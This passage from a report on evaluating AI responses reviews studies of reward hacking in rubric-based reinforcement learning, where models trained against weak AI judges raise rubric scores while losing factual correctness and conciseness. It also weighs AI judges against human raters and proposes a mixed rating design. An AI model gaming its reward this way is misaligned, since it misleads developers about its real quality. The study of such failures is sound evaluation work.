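In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. At the data company Scale AI, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models not used in the training checked the results.

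With the weak judge, the training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of the criteria the judge had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65 percent. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel compared the medical model trained with that judge against the original model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics probably contributed to this pattern, because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded including something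 and only about 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content.

No people rated the overall quality of the answers, so the finding that the trained model got worse depends on AI judges. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with each other. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On hard medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and then fell. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a fixed amount, its scores wouldn't have fallen while the training judge's rose. Ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step helped. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in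 training was 57.4 percent when about half the criteria were dropped and 50.4 percent when none were, though both models still declined from their peaks. This team also included Scale AI researchers, and its judges were also AI models.

Gains from rubric training can persist under other judges. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a reward that combined retrieval signals with a rubric based on expert knowledge produced better answers according to two judges from different model families, neither of which saw the rubric.

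The closest work on social behavior is *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which rewarded a model for maintaining relationships and seeking knowledge as well as for reaching its goal in simulated social situations. The model reached its goals better than every model it was compared with, but this doesn't show that its responses were appropriate, because a speaker can reach a goal and still be rude.

A rubric for sociocultural fit could easily go wrong in the way Mahmoud and colleagues describe. If it rewards mentioning local customs, a model trained on it may bring up the *parastas* with every bereaved Romanian. The rubric should also penalize responses that mention customs that don't suit the reader. A developer who trains on a rubric needs other evidence that the model has improved, preferably from people who rate new conversations without seeing the criteria.

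### What two raters cost

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had three administrative assistants each grade 47 student essays. Each assistant took about five hours and cost $300, at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19. Compared with expert scores, the assistants' average error was about 16 percent of the scale, and GPT-4.1's was about 3 percentage points smaller. GPT-4.1 used one plain rubric in one call, and more elaborate methods generally didn't improve on that.

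The assistants weren't trained assessors, who would probably be more accurate and more expensive. The prices are from July 2025. The comparison also assumes that expert scores already exist, but a company grading appropriateness would have to pay for those as well.

At the same speeds and prices, two people scoring 10,000 responses would take 2,128 hours and cost about $128,000. The AI judge would take 2,128 seconds, or about 35 minutes, and cost about $40.

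A second AI judge would also be cheap, but it wouldn't be an independent check. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several systems make the same 5,003 judgments. The three language models cost between about $2 and $20 each. When Jev, a cheaper classifier, was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their errors had been independent.

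### A mixed design

A company could use people where their judgment adds the most:

1. Two trained raters from the intended community separately score 40 anchor responses, then discuss their differences and agree on a score for each.
2. The AI judge scores the anchors, and the company corrects any consistent harshness or leniency.
3. The judge scores all the remaining responses.
4. The two raters separately score a random 200 of these without seeing the judge's scores.

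Each rater reads 240 responses. At RAND's pace, this takes 51 hours in total and costs about $3,060. The judge adds $40, which brings the total to 2.4 percent of the cost of having two people score everything. A week of training for each rater, as the FBI requires, would add $4,800 at the same hourly rate. A more authentic test with longer conversations would cost more because the raters would need more time to read them.

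The 200 responses have to be a random sample. If raters read only the responses the judge scored with low confidence, they would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. The company should reuse the anchors to recalibrate the judge after every model update, and keep them out of any training data.

The random sample also lets the company correct the overall average. It fits a line that predicts human scores from the judge's scores in the sample, then applies the line to all the responses. If the two sets of scores correlate at $r$, then $n$ responses scored by people give about as precise an average as

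$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

would without the judge. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, correlations between AI and human scores were mostly between .5 and .7. In that range, 200 human-scored responses are worth between 267 and 392. This is a modest saving, so a company that only wants an average could manage with a few hundred human scores and no AI judge. The judge is more useful for comparing many kinds of request, or for finding bad responses that people should read.

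Raters need that extra search to find rare faults. If they find no serious insult in 200 random responses, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or about 150 of the 10,000. They could also read the responses the judge scored lowest and any conversations where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as those about a death. The company should leave these extra scores out of the average because the responses weren't chosen at random.
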